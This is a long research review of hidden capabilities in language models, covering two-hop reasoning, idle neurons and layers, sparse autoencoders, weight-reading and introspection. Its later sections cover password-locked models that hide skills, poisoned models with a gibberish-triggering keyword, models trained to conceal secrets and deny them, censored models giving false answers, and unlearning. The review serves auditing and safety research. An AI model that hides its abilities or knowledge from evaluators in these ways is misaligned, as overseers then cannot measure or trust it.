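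Even a correct answer would be ambiguous, because a model could link "Superstition" to Stevie Wonder's mother, Lula, from a text that mentions both, without identifying the singer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts that no earlier training text could have connected. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they sometimes could when one of the facts was real. GPT-4o failed in the same way as Llama 3 8B, so scale alone didn't remove the limitation.

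The order of a model's layers may explain why two-hop questions are hard to answer directly. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", the model must find the mother first and then look up her boss in a later layer. If training stored the fact about the boss only in an early layer, that layer has already run by the time the mother's name is available, so the model would need a second copy of the fact in a later layer. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested this by measuring how much transformers of different sizes could memorise. The results fit the idea that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it writes out the steps. But probes on the hidden states didn't confirm it.

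*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes much the same failure, in which the model often retrieves the middle answer but the later layers don't use it. The paper proposes a looped architecture that passes the hidden states through the same layers again, so that a fact needs to be stored only once. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) finds that models can learn to answer multi-hop questions without written steps, but only with a great deal of training data.

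The most recent measurement requires no recall. *Physics of Language Models*, part 4.2 (2026), from the same series as the experiments with invented biographies, puts all the facts in the prompt. Three sentences give people's birth years, three more each say that somebody was born in the same year as one of those people, and a seventh asks for a birth year. The model has to follow one link and pick one of three years, so guessing gets 33.3%.

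No model in the study reliably beat guessing, even at 8B parameters and one trillion training tokens. The 8B transformers came closest, at about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Other wordings, answer formats and hybrid architectures didn't change the result. The researchers interpret the 8B transformers' performance as the first sign of the skill, which required 8B parameters to appear. One trillion tokens is less than a fifteenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, so a commercial 8B model may well do better. For most two-hop questions, a simple way to avoid the problem is to let the model write down the middle answer.

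### Which sizes researchers have tested

The table collects these results with the ones on facts, truth and reasoning, and gives the sizes of the models behind each.

| Kind of evidence | Sizes tested | What happened as models grew |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts that the model can't recall directly | 1B–27B | Recall of stored facts improved, but the unrecalled ones levelled off at about 40% of all facts |
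| Wrong answers corrected by the first token of the right one | 0.27B–72B | Nearly the same share, 40–50%, in most models |
| Directions in hidden states that separate true from false | 7B–70B | More general in Llama 2, and little difference between 8B and 70B in Llama 3 |
| Shortest added program for school mathematics | 3B–32B | The 32B model did better with 545 bytes than the 7B model with 625 KB |
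| Reasoning recovered by steering a base model | 0.5B–32B | Higher in small models after reinforcement learning, higher in large ones after distillation |
| Fine-tuning to predict later abilities | 3B–13B, and 7B–70B on one programming test | The shift depended on pretraining loss, with no separate effect of size |
| Random weight changes that match or beat the original | 0.5B–32B | Rose from 0–8% to 60–64% |
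| Gains from selecting and voting | 0.5B–8B | No clear trend above 1.5B |
| Middle answers in two-hop questions | 7B–70B | First hop more frequent, second hop flat |
| Two-hop questions with the facts in the prompt | up to 8B | First sign of success at 8B |

The rows show different trends, partly because they measure different things. Larger models store more and need less help to use it, so the total capability that someone can draw out of them rises with size. But the share that stays hidden fell for recalled facts and hardly changed for first-token hints. The main evidence that hidden capability grows with size is the density of random weight changes, which nobody has measured above 32B, and the intermediate answers in two-hop questions, where the results come from one family of models.

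Most of the evidence at 70B comes from Llama models, and none of these studies goes beyond 72B, although BLOOM, Falcon 180B and gpt-oss-120b are free to download. All three are awkward to study. BLOOM and Falcon date from 2022 and 2023, so comparing them with a recent 32B model would mix the effect of size with several years of better training data. gpt-oss-120b has no public base model to compare it with, and random noise may affect a mixture-of-experts model differently from a dense one.

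Some of these experiments need less computing than they seem to. Repeating the density measurement on a dense 180B model would take about 5.6 times as much computing per token as it did at 32B. The other option is to forecast a larger model's capabilities by fine-tuning a smaller one. Going from 70B to 180B on the same training data multiplies the training compute by about 2.6, which is within the range where fine-tuning predicted MMLU and GSM8K scores but outside the range for CommonsenseQA and CoLA. Developers usually add data along with parameters, which makes the increase in compute larger.

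## What do the internal parts of a large model contain?

If larger models have capabilities they don't normally show, some of these might be in parts that ordinary text never activates. Researchers check this by recording which parts are active on a large sample of text, or by removing parts to see which abilities the model loses.

### Neurons that never fire

A layer's feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, which act as pattern detectors. Each neuron passes a weighted sum of the hidden state's values through a simple function, and the result sets how strongly the neuron adds its own list of numbers to the hidden state. In Meta's OPT models, the function is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero, so a neuron with a negative sum is off and adds nothing.

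Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran OPT models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, code, legal texts and medical abstracts. In some layers of the 66B model, which have 36,864 neurons each, more than 70% of the neurons were "dead", meaning they never activated on this text. The dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models generally had more of them.

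The likely reason is that early layers deal with simple patterns, such as particular words, and the number of these patterns is limited. A wide layer can have a neuron for each one and still have neurons left over. The 66B model has 5,351 neurons that respond to between one and five tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles".

However, a neuron that stays off throughout a sample of 20 million tokens could still activate as often as about once in every 7 million, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be about 15,000 times in a training text of 100 billion tokens. Voita and colleagues accept that some of the dead neurons may detect patterns too rare for their sample. A neuron that detected a secret trigger would also appear dead if the sample didn't contain the trigger.

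Most newer models replace ReLU with smoother functions that almost never output exactly zero, so researchers have to ask how many small values they can ignore. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept the largest values in each block until they made up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. If the values are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and the share is 90%, the rule keeps the 5, 3 and 1 and removes the other two. They then found the largest fraction they could remove while keeping 99% of the model's accuracy on nine question sets. Across Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, that fraction tended to grow with model size. The removed values differ from one input to the next, however, so the result doesn't identify any neuron that could always be removed.

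### Heads and layers a model can lose

Attention consists of parallel units called heads, each of which can pick out different earlier tokens. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested twelve ways of finding heads that contribute almost nothing on a given input. They used 14 models of 0.5B to 14B parameters, switched the heads off separately for each input, and measured accuracy on MMLU. On average, they could switch off 12% of heads and stay within 1% of the original accuracy, with a range from 6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 21% for one version of OLMo 2 7B. These figures are slightly too high because each is the best result from many methods tried on the same test.

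An attention head that is inactive on one input is often active on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo et al., 2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on computer code from GitHub. Someone who tested the model only on encyclopedia articles would conclude that it doesn't need that head.

Removing whole layers is a much harsher test. If a block of layers adds little to the hidden state, the layers after it should receive almost the same input without it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measured the change across a block of $n$ layers as an angle between the hidden states $x$ before and after it:

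$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)} \cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\|x^{(\ell)}\|\,\|x^{(\ell+n)}\|}\right).$$

A distance of 0 means that the two states point the same way, and 0.5 means that they are perpendicular. The researchers removed the block with the smallest distance, which was usually deep in the network, and then repaired the join with LoRA training on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text.

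Researchers could remove 40% of Llama 2 70B's 80 layers, and in some tests nearly half, with little loss on MMLU after repair training. When they removed more, accuracy collapsed to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy held until about 35% of the layers were gone in Mistral 7B and about 20% in the Qwen models. The repair training probably didn't teach the models the lost facts. When the researchers removed the deepest layers without searching for the best block to remove, accuracy was close to guessing before the repair training, but afterward it was nearly as good as with the search.

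The picture changes with the test. On GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a set of common-sense questions, Llama 2 70B got worse as soon as the researchers removed any layers at all. *FinerCut* (2024), which proposes a rival pruning method, includes a re-run of the Gromov method on Llama 2 7B with a quarter of the layers removed:

| Test | Original | A quarter of layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 47.1% | 44.4% |
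| WinoGrande (whom a pronoun refers to) | 68.3% | 64.0% |
| Easy school science | 74.0% | 50.5% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 76.2% | 49.2% |
| Average of eight tests | 62.8% | 50.4% |

The smaller model kept almost all of its MMLU score but did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Gromov and colleagues found that scores on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, held up about as well as MMLU scores, so the outcome probably depends on how well the repair goes. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single layer can sharply cut scores on GSM8K and on a programming test, though removing some layers, such as certain early ones in Qwen, makes almost no difference. Many of the layers that matter for these two tests would have seemed idle if tested only on MMLU.

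Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the model's prediction of the next word about as much as skipping an early layer did, but hardly affected its predictions of later words. The second half therefore seems mostly to refine the current prediction and to produce few intermediate results that later steps use.

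Csordás and colleagues also found no evidence that models use more layers for harder mathematics or for questions with more steps. They then trained linear maps from the layers of a small Qwen model to those of a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model does the same computation in smaller steps. This fits the two-hop results, where a 70B model was no better than a 7B model at using the middle answer. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends the analysis to Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B to 32B and reports that the share of layers doing the main computation stays about the same as models grow.

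### Why an idle part is not a stored skill

A figure like 70% dead neurons does not imply a large reserve of ability. Training adjusts a ReLU neuron's weights only on text where the neuron comes on, so a neuron that stayed off from the start still has roughly its random starting weights. Forcing it on would mostly add noise to the hidden state. Some neurons may have died partway through training and kept traces of what they did earlier, but nothing suggests that they hold a usable skill, which would normally need many neurons working together.

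Layers that researchers can remove are a different case, because those layers were working. If a model scores as well on a test without them, the remaining layers are enough for that test. The removed layers may have duplicated other layers' work, or done work that the test doesn't measure. The drops in GSM8K scores suggest the second explanation for many of them.

Idle parts of a model matter for latent capability when they are idle only on some inputs. A neuron that responds to a rare pattern, or a head that works only on code, contributes nothing until the model receives the right text. To learn what such parts would do, researchers need to know what the activity inside a model means, because a count of the parts gives them little information.

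### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one by one. The usual explanation is superposition. A model seems to represent each property of a text, such as being in French, as a direction in the hidden state, and it has many more properties to represent than the hidden state has numbers. A hidden state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other. Far more directions fit if the angles can be slightly off, and they rarely interfere with each other as long as only a few properties are present at once.

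A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It turns a hidden state $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from the list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + c .$$

The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$ are what training adjusts. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. In the original design, training minimises

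$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i ,$$

where the first term punishes a bad copy and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, punishes using many features.

For a small example, take a hidden state with only two numbers and three features: "French" points along (1, 0), "legal" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "angry" along (−0.5, −0.87). They sit 120 degrees apart, so three properties share two numbers. Suppose the hidden state is (−1, 1.73), which is a "legal" direction of strength 2, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Here is the loss for four possible lists:

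| French, legal, angry | Rebuilt state | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1, 3, 1 | (−1, 1.73) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 12 | 0.2 | 12.2 |

The first two lists reproduce the state perfectly, and only the sparsity penalty favours "legal text" over "legal, and a bit French and angry too". The penalty also makes the method underestimate how strong features are, because a strength of 1.95 gives a loss of 0.1975, slightly lower than the loss at the correct strength of 2. Many newer versions drop the penalty. The TopK version, for example, instead keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

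The autoencoder produces numbered features without any predefined concepts such as French or law. People or a language model then read the texts on which each feature is strongest and write a label for it.

### Public dictionaries and their limits

Training these dictionaries is expensive, so several groups have published theirs. Llama Scope, from a team led by Zhengfu He in 2024, has 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. There are two at each of four positions in all 32 layers, one with 32,000 features and one with 128,000. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, from the same year, has more than 400 dictionaries and over 30 million features in total. It covers every layer of Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B but only some layers of the 27B model. A successor from December 2025 covers the Gemma 3 family up to 27B. Much less is available for larger models. The interpretability company Goodfire published a dictionary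 for Llama 3.3 70B in 2025, but it covers only one layer.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on the random numbers its training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only those numbers. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on one feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders varied more from run to run than the older design, which uses a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way of breaking up hidden states but not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

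In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. The stable features held most of the information needed to rebuild the hidden state and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Together, though, the unstable features described a part of the hidden state that did reappear from run to run. The 30% figure therefore overstates how much two runs differ in how they describe the model, but a person searching for one particular feature still can't rely on finding it.

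Feature labels are another weak point. A language model can usually write a label based on the texts that activate a feature, but for many features the label is vague or fails to predict when the feature will activate again. Other features have a clear label that is wrong in some cases. David Chanin and colleagues showed in 2024 that a feature which seems to mean "this word starts with S" can stay off for some words that do start with S, because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Many of the resulting features got about as good labelling scores as features from trained models, because text has patterns whether or not a model has learned anything from it.

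A plain linear probe is often better than autoencoder features for detecting a property that is already known. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes built on autoencoder features across more than 100 classification tasks, including cases with few examples or wrong labels, where the features might have been expected to help. These probes sometimes did better on individual tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. AxBench, a comparison on Gemma 2 from the same year, found that autoencoders were also worse than simpler methods for steering, and that ordinary prompting beat all of them.

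The dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows which property to look for, as when comparing base and reasoning models. They are weak evidence about whether a model has a particular skill. A model may have a dangerous skill even if nobody finds a feature for it, because the skill may be spread over several features, or its feature may be mislabelled or missing from that particular run. Finding a feature for a topic such as chemical synthesis shows only that the model represents the topic, which it must do even to read about it.

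### Describing hidden states in words

Newer methods skip the dictionary and ask a language model to say what a hidden state contains. In their December 2025 work on Activation Oracles, Adam Karvonen and colleagues insert a hidden state from one model into the input of another, in place of an ordinary token, and add a question such as "What is this text about?" They train the second model on many such pairs of states and questions with known answers. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, discusses these oracles alongside natural-language autoencoders, which need no labelled answers. In these autoencoders, one model writes a description of a hidden state and another tries to rebuild the state from the description alone.

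Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models to hold a fact or a tendency, then gave the oracle hidden states from ordinary prompts that didn't mention it. The oracle could often recover the information, although it had never trained on states from a fine-tuned model. It matched or beat other methods that use the model's internals on all four of the paper's main tests, and on three of them it beat every other method tested, including questioning the model.

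The describing model may add facts from its own training. Given a state from the word "Paris", it might write "the capital of France, on the Seine" even if the state contains nothing about a river. Millicent Li and colleagues found in 2025 that a describer could do well on some popular benchmarks without seeing the hidden states. In their controlled tests, descriptions often reflected information from the describer rather than from the model under study. Accuracy on set questions also doesn't show what share of a free-form description is invented, because a set question has one checkable answer and a paragraph may contain ten claims. A natural-language autoencoder checks each description by rebuilding the state from it, but a description can contain enough true detail to rebuild the state and still include false sentences.

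This is a serious difficulty for latent knowledge. A description would be most useful where nobody can check it, and without a check, readers can't tell a plausible guess from a discovery.

### Reading the weights without running the model

In November 2026 a team at MIT led by Rikiya Takehi reported that a language model could also interpret a network without reading its hidden states. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined the weights of a tiny network and correctly worked out that it had been trained to play the video game Pong. Hindustan Times quoted Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher outside the project, who thought the ability probably came from training on people's earlier experiments of this kind.

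Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test at the Alan Turing Institute within days. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts, across four networks. After the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so their earlier answers had depended on the weights. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro named the right game in 11 of 12 attempts.

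Most of this comes from the first layer. Each network sees a 10-by-10 board, and each first-layer weight belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. During training, squares where nothing ever appears give no signal, so their weights stay small. The weights therefore form a picture of the board, and a person can see the paddle in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man in a simple heatmap.

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own to test whether Astra could interpret more than the picture. Astra located the objects but mostly missed what the actions did. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game every time, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In a game where an asteroid dodges a spaceship's bullets, it described the movement well but never identified that the ship was firing, and it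 called the game Frogger in all three attempts.

The Turing team also tested whether a reader can find something hidden in a language model. They trained two OLMo 3 models of 190 million parameters and poisoned one so that a keyword makes it write gibberish. Astra could read the weights as text but couldn't run any code.

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance of doing as well by guessing |
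|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by a little extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Malicious adapter, beside a harmless one | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, beside a harmless one (two settings) | 13 and 17 of 32 | above 40% |

Astra did not find the keyword in any run or describe what the poisoned or malicious models did. In the easy case, its evidence was that a few rare tokens had trained values in one model but still had their random initial values in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which draws on the whole vocabulary. The 32 adapter cases reused the same four adapters, so the 1% figure overstates the evidence.

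A network's weights are much easier to read when they have a clean design. Astra had also written its own network to play Breakout, in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero. Without running this network, Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated it back into a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions the researchers tried. Ordinary training makes nearly every weight non-zero and spreads each function over many weights.

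The other danger is that a model examining weights will give a familiar answer that the weights don't support. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. It correctly calculated from stored statistics that one network had trained for only about three steps. But it named CIFAR-10, a popular image set, as the training data for networks trained on CIFAR-10, for networks trained on pictures of fast food, and, with 45% confidence, for a network whose weights Ahmed had scrambled. When given a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, it described photographs of animals and labeled one output "frog", though that output's main feature responded mostly to trees.

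Some of the clearest measurements of how readily a model invents an account of another network's contents come from Ahmed and the Turing experiments. Ahmed's most informative control reordered the CIFAR-10 classes, moving vehicles to new output positions. Opus 5.5 still found which outputs belonged together, but it misidentified every pair of classes it went on to interpret because it relied on its memory of the standard order. In the Turing experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

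*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested systems on 42 tasks involving networks of 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. The strongest systems could read small networks and write simple controllers, but couldn't yet repair language models by editing them. Size is part of the problem. A 7B model written out as text would run to tens of billions of tokens, so a reader has to choose which parts to examine before it knows what to look for. Weight Oracles, a 2026 method that Ahmed describes, trains a model to read weights and uses ordinary code for some of the arithmetic. It simulates transformers with up to 99% accuracy, but these are also small.

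### Asking the model about itself

The easiest way to find out what a model contains is to ask it, but its answers are hard to trust because its training data includes many descriptions of how language models work, which it can repeat. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed a test with a known answer. He computed a steering vector for a concept, such as "bread", added it to a model's hidden states, and asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought and what the thought was about. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never claimed to notice one when none had been inserted.

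Ely Hahami and colleagues repeated the experiment with the much smaller open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and also got about 20%. The model's performance collapsed when it had to pick the concept from a list or answer a differently worded yes-or-no question about whether an insertion had taken place. However, it could judge whether an insertion was weak, moderate, strong or very strong with up to 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%.

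Naming the concept is weaker evidence of detection than it seems, because steering a model towards "bread" makes it more likely to write about bread whatever the question. It may therefore say "bread" without having detected anything. A February 2026 design by Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoids much of this problem. They inserted the concept into a 32B Qwen model only while it read an earlier part of the conversation, and stopped before asking the question. The model could then access the concept only through the traces left in its record of the earlier text.

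After researchers inserted a concept into the Qwen model, it almost always denied that anything had happened. But when the researchers translated the hidden states of its middle layers into vocabulary terms, the signal for "yes" was clearly stronger after an insertion, and it faded in the last few layers. Accurately explaining to the model how such detection might work raised the rate at which it reported insertions from 0.3% to about 40%, while false alarms rose by less than one percentage point. There were nine possible concepts, so identifying the inserted one perfectly would take 3.2 bits of information. The model's answers carried about 0.6 bits before the explanation and about 1 bit after it, so they depended to some degree on which concept was inserted.

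This is a small and unusually clear example of a latent capability. Uzay Macar and colleagues, also in 2026, found similar evidence in other open models. Removing the direction that makes a model refuse requests raised detection by about 50 percentage points, with little effect on false alarms. Post-training may teach models to deny having inner states, which could account for some of the denials. But the group found the ability only in post-trained models, so post-training seems to both produce the ability and help suppress it.

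How much a model can detect about the inserted concept is less certain. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that large open models can often detect an anomaly without being able to identify it, and that their wrong answers tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

These experiments also concern only hidden states. A stored skill that the prompt doesn't activate leaves no trace in those states for the model to report. A model that detects an inserted concept 40% of the time might therefore be no better than an outsider at identifying which languages it could speak after a little fine-tuning, or which keyword would make it write gibberish. Researchers could test this by training a model to hide a known ability, asking it about that ability, and comparing its answers with those of a similar model that has been given only the same documentation.

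## Can a capability that was deliberately hidden or removed be found again?

When researchers search an ordinary model for hidden skills and find nothing, they can't tell whether it has none or the search missed them. Some groups therefore hide a skill in a model themselves, then try to recover it with methods that don't rely on knowing how they hid it. Because they know which skill they hid, they can score each method. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

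### Skills locked behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained 7B models to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. In the training examples, prompts with the password had good answers, and prompts without it had answers from a much weaker model, in most cases Pythia 1B.

They define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies part of the skill. The password counts as reasonable because it contains no information about how to program.

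The researchers locked four skills behind a password: programming, competition mathematics, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password, and tested them on new problems. For the three skills that require long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

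Recovering the hidden capability on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a single letter gives the model less information than a full written answer. The weak model also picks the right letter fairly often by chance, so a right letter is much weaker evidence of good behaviour than a long program that works.

Training on one kind of mathematics problem also restored the models' skill on the other kinds. Training on one locked skill could bring back another that the researchers had locked with a different password, though this worked less evenly across the subjects of MMLU. Training on subjects that had not been locked did little to restore the locked ones.

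Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations recovered only part of the hidden capability. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B became better than Llama 7B but stayed well short of what they could do with the password, however many answers they saw. On the code explanations, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate their style. Answers from the strong model that the locked models had originally copied brought scores close to the maximum on every task.

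Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but the model must occasionally produce a correct answer to reward. Locked models that imitated a reasonably competent weak model recovered most of their programming skill through reinforcement learning. It worked less well on mathematics for models that imitated Pythia 1B, which is so bad at the subject that its imitators almost never produce a correct solution.

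These failures matter most when a model is more capable than its evaluators. If the best available demonstrations are worse than what the model can do, evaluators who train it on them will underestimate it. Greenblatt and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

### A harder lock

Whether a hidden skill can be found also depends on how well the researchers hid it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models and on a tougher version trained with circuit-breaking. This training pushes a model's hidden states on chosen inputs away from their original values, which disrupts the computation and not just the answer.

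| Hidden skill | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, both kinds of lock | Recovered the skill | Failed | Recovered the skill |
| Programming, circuit-breaking lock | Failed | Failed | Recovered the skill |

Combining methods improved the results, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever a tester has access to the weights. The difference between the multiple-choice and coding tasks may come from the length of the answer. A prompt that briefly bypasses the lock can produce the right letter, but writing a working program requires the skill to stay available for hundreds of tokens.

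The table may overstate how well prompting recovers hidden capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their password-locked models are a poor test of clever prompts, because they made no special effort to train the models to resist such prompts. A prompt's success on these models is therefore weak evidence that it would work on models trained more thoroughly to resist prompting.

### Secrets and censorship

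Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, hid information instead of skills. They trained Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. They trained other copies to give advice that suits a woman, or a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey encoded instructions, such as "reply in Polish", and never reveal them. The training texts never state the word or the gender, so the models have to infer them from the pattern of the answers.

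A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret using one search method at a time. The methods that worked best made the model with the secret continue a text instead of answering a question. The researchers either wrote the opening words of its reply or had it write the user's next message. With either method, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the user's gender and on the encoded instructions. Random guessing would get the gender right 50% of the time, and the auditor had five guesses at each instruction. The secret word was much harder to find because the training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

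Reading the hidden states also helped the auditor, but less, because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret. As a check, the researchers gave the auditor the same kind of information from the original models, without the added training. That information didn't help, except a little with the encoded instructions, which Llama could already partly decode.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied concealment that researchers hadn't created for an experiment. Chinese developers train their open models to avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Qwen3 32B usually gives false answers about these subjects but sometimes gives true ones, so it must hold at least some of the facts.

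One study tested Qwen3 32B and a related 8B model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 90 questions about sensitive subjects on which they are censored. It checked their answers against more than 1,500 facts taken from the answers of GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't censored on these subjects, and verified by another model. Ten ordinary answers per question from the 8B model contained 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, ten answers contained 73%. The training examples had nothing to do with the sensitive subjects, so the extra facts must already have been in the model.

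The next table compares the methods on planted secrets and on censored models.

| Method | Planted secrets (9B and 70B) | Censored models (8B and 32B) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers write the opening of the reply | Over 90% on two of three secrets | More true facts, fewer refusals |
| Model writes the user's next message | Over 90% on two of three secrets | Less honest than with no method at all |
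| Examples of the wanted behaviour in the prompt | Little effect | Among the best |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Some help on two of three secrets | No clear help |
| Random noise in the hidden states | Little effect | Not tried |
| Fine-tuning on general honesty | Not tried | Among the best |

Two of the rows have nearly opposite results in the two columns. Having the model write the user's next message was one of the best methods for finding planted secrets, but it made the censored models worse. The 32B model wrote the user's message and then gave its own censored answer.

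Some of the successful methods probably worked by weakening the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Adding examples of ordinary conversation to the prompt raised honesty, even though the examples had nothing to do with truthfulness. Fine-tuning on a standard set of chat instructions also raised it. Letting the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format was also among the best methods. Both this and the prompt examples worked on three larger censored models too, including the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. No method removed all the falsehoods.

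The censored models could also recognise their own false answers. When the researchers showed a model one of its answers as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate, the model judged it nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Linear probes did about as well in the 8B model and somewhat worse in the 32B model. Probes did far worse on sycophantic answers in the study by Ying and colleagues, where the model may really have changed its mind.

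### Covered up or gone

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a model entirely. It usually makes the model fail questions about the chosen subject. But a password-locked model also fails questions without the password, so a low score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should have come out no differently, apart from chance. In symbols,

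$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning, $U$ the unlearning method, and $I$ the mutual information, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can directly measure whether unlearning removed a fact from a large model's weights or only hid it, so Deeb and Roger use an indirect test. They make a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of 785 events of the twentieth century. Then they retrain it on 628 of them and ask about the other 157. Learning the year of one event doesn't help the model work out the year of an unrelated one, so if it can then date the 157 events, their years must have been in its weights all along, and the retraining only undid a general suppression of them.

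The score is a ratio of two accuracies on the facts left out of the retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

Random guessing on four-option questions gives about 25% accuracy, so the ratio doesn't fall to zero even if unlearning works perfectly. If the original model scores 80%, the lowest expected ratio is about 31%.

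Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. One raises the model's error on the unwanted facts, another (RMU) disrupts its hidden states on the subject, and the third trains it on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left the rest of the model's knowledge mostly intact. Harsher unlearning did little to prevent recovery. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, retraining still recovered the years it had been trained to forget.

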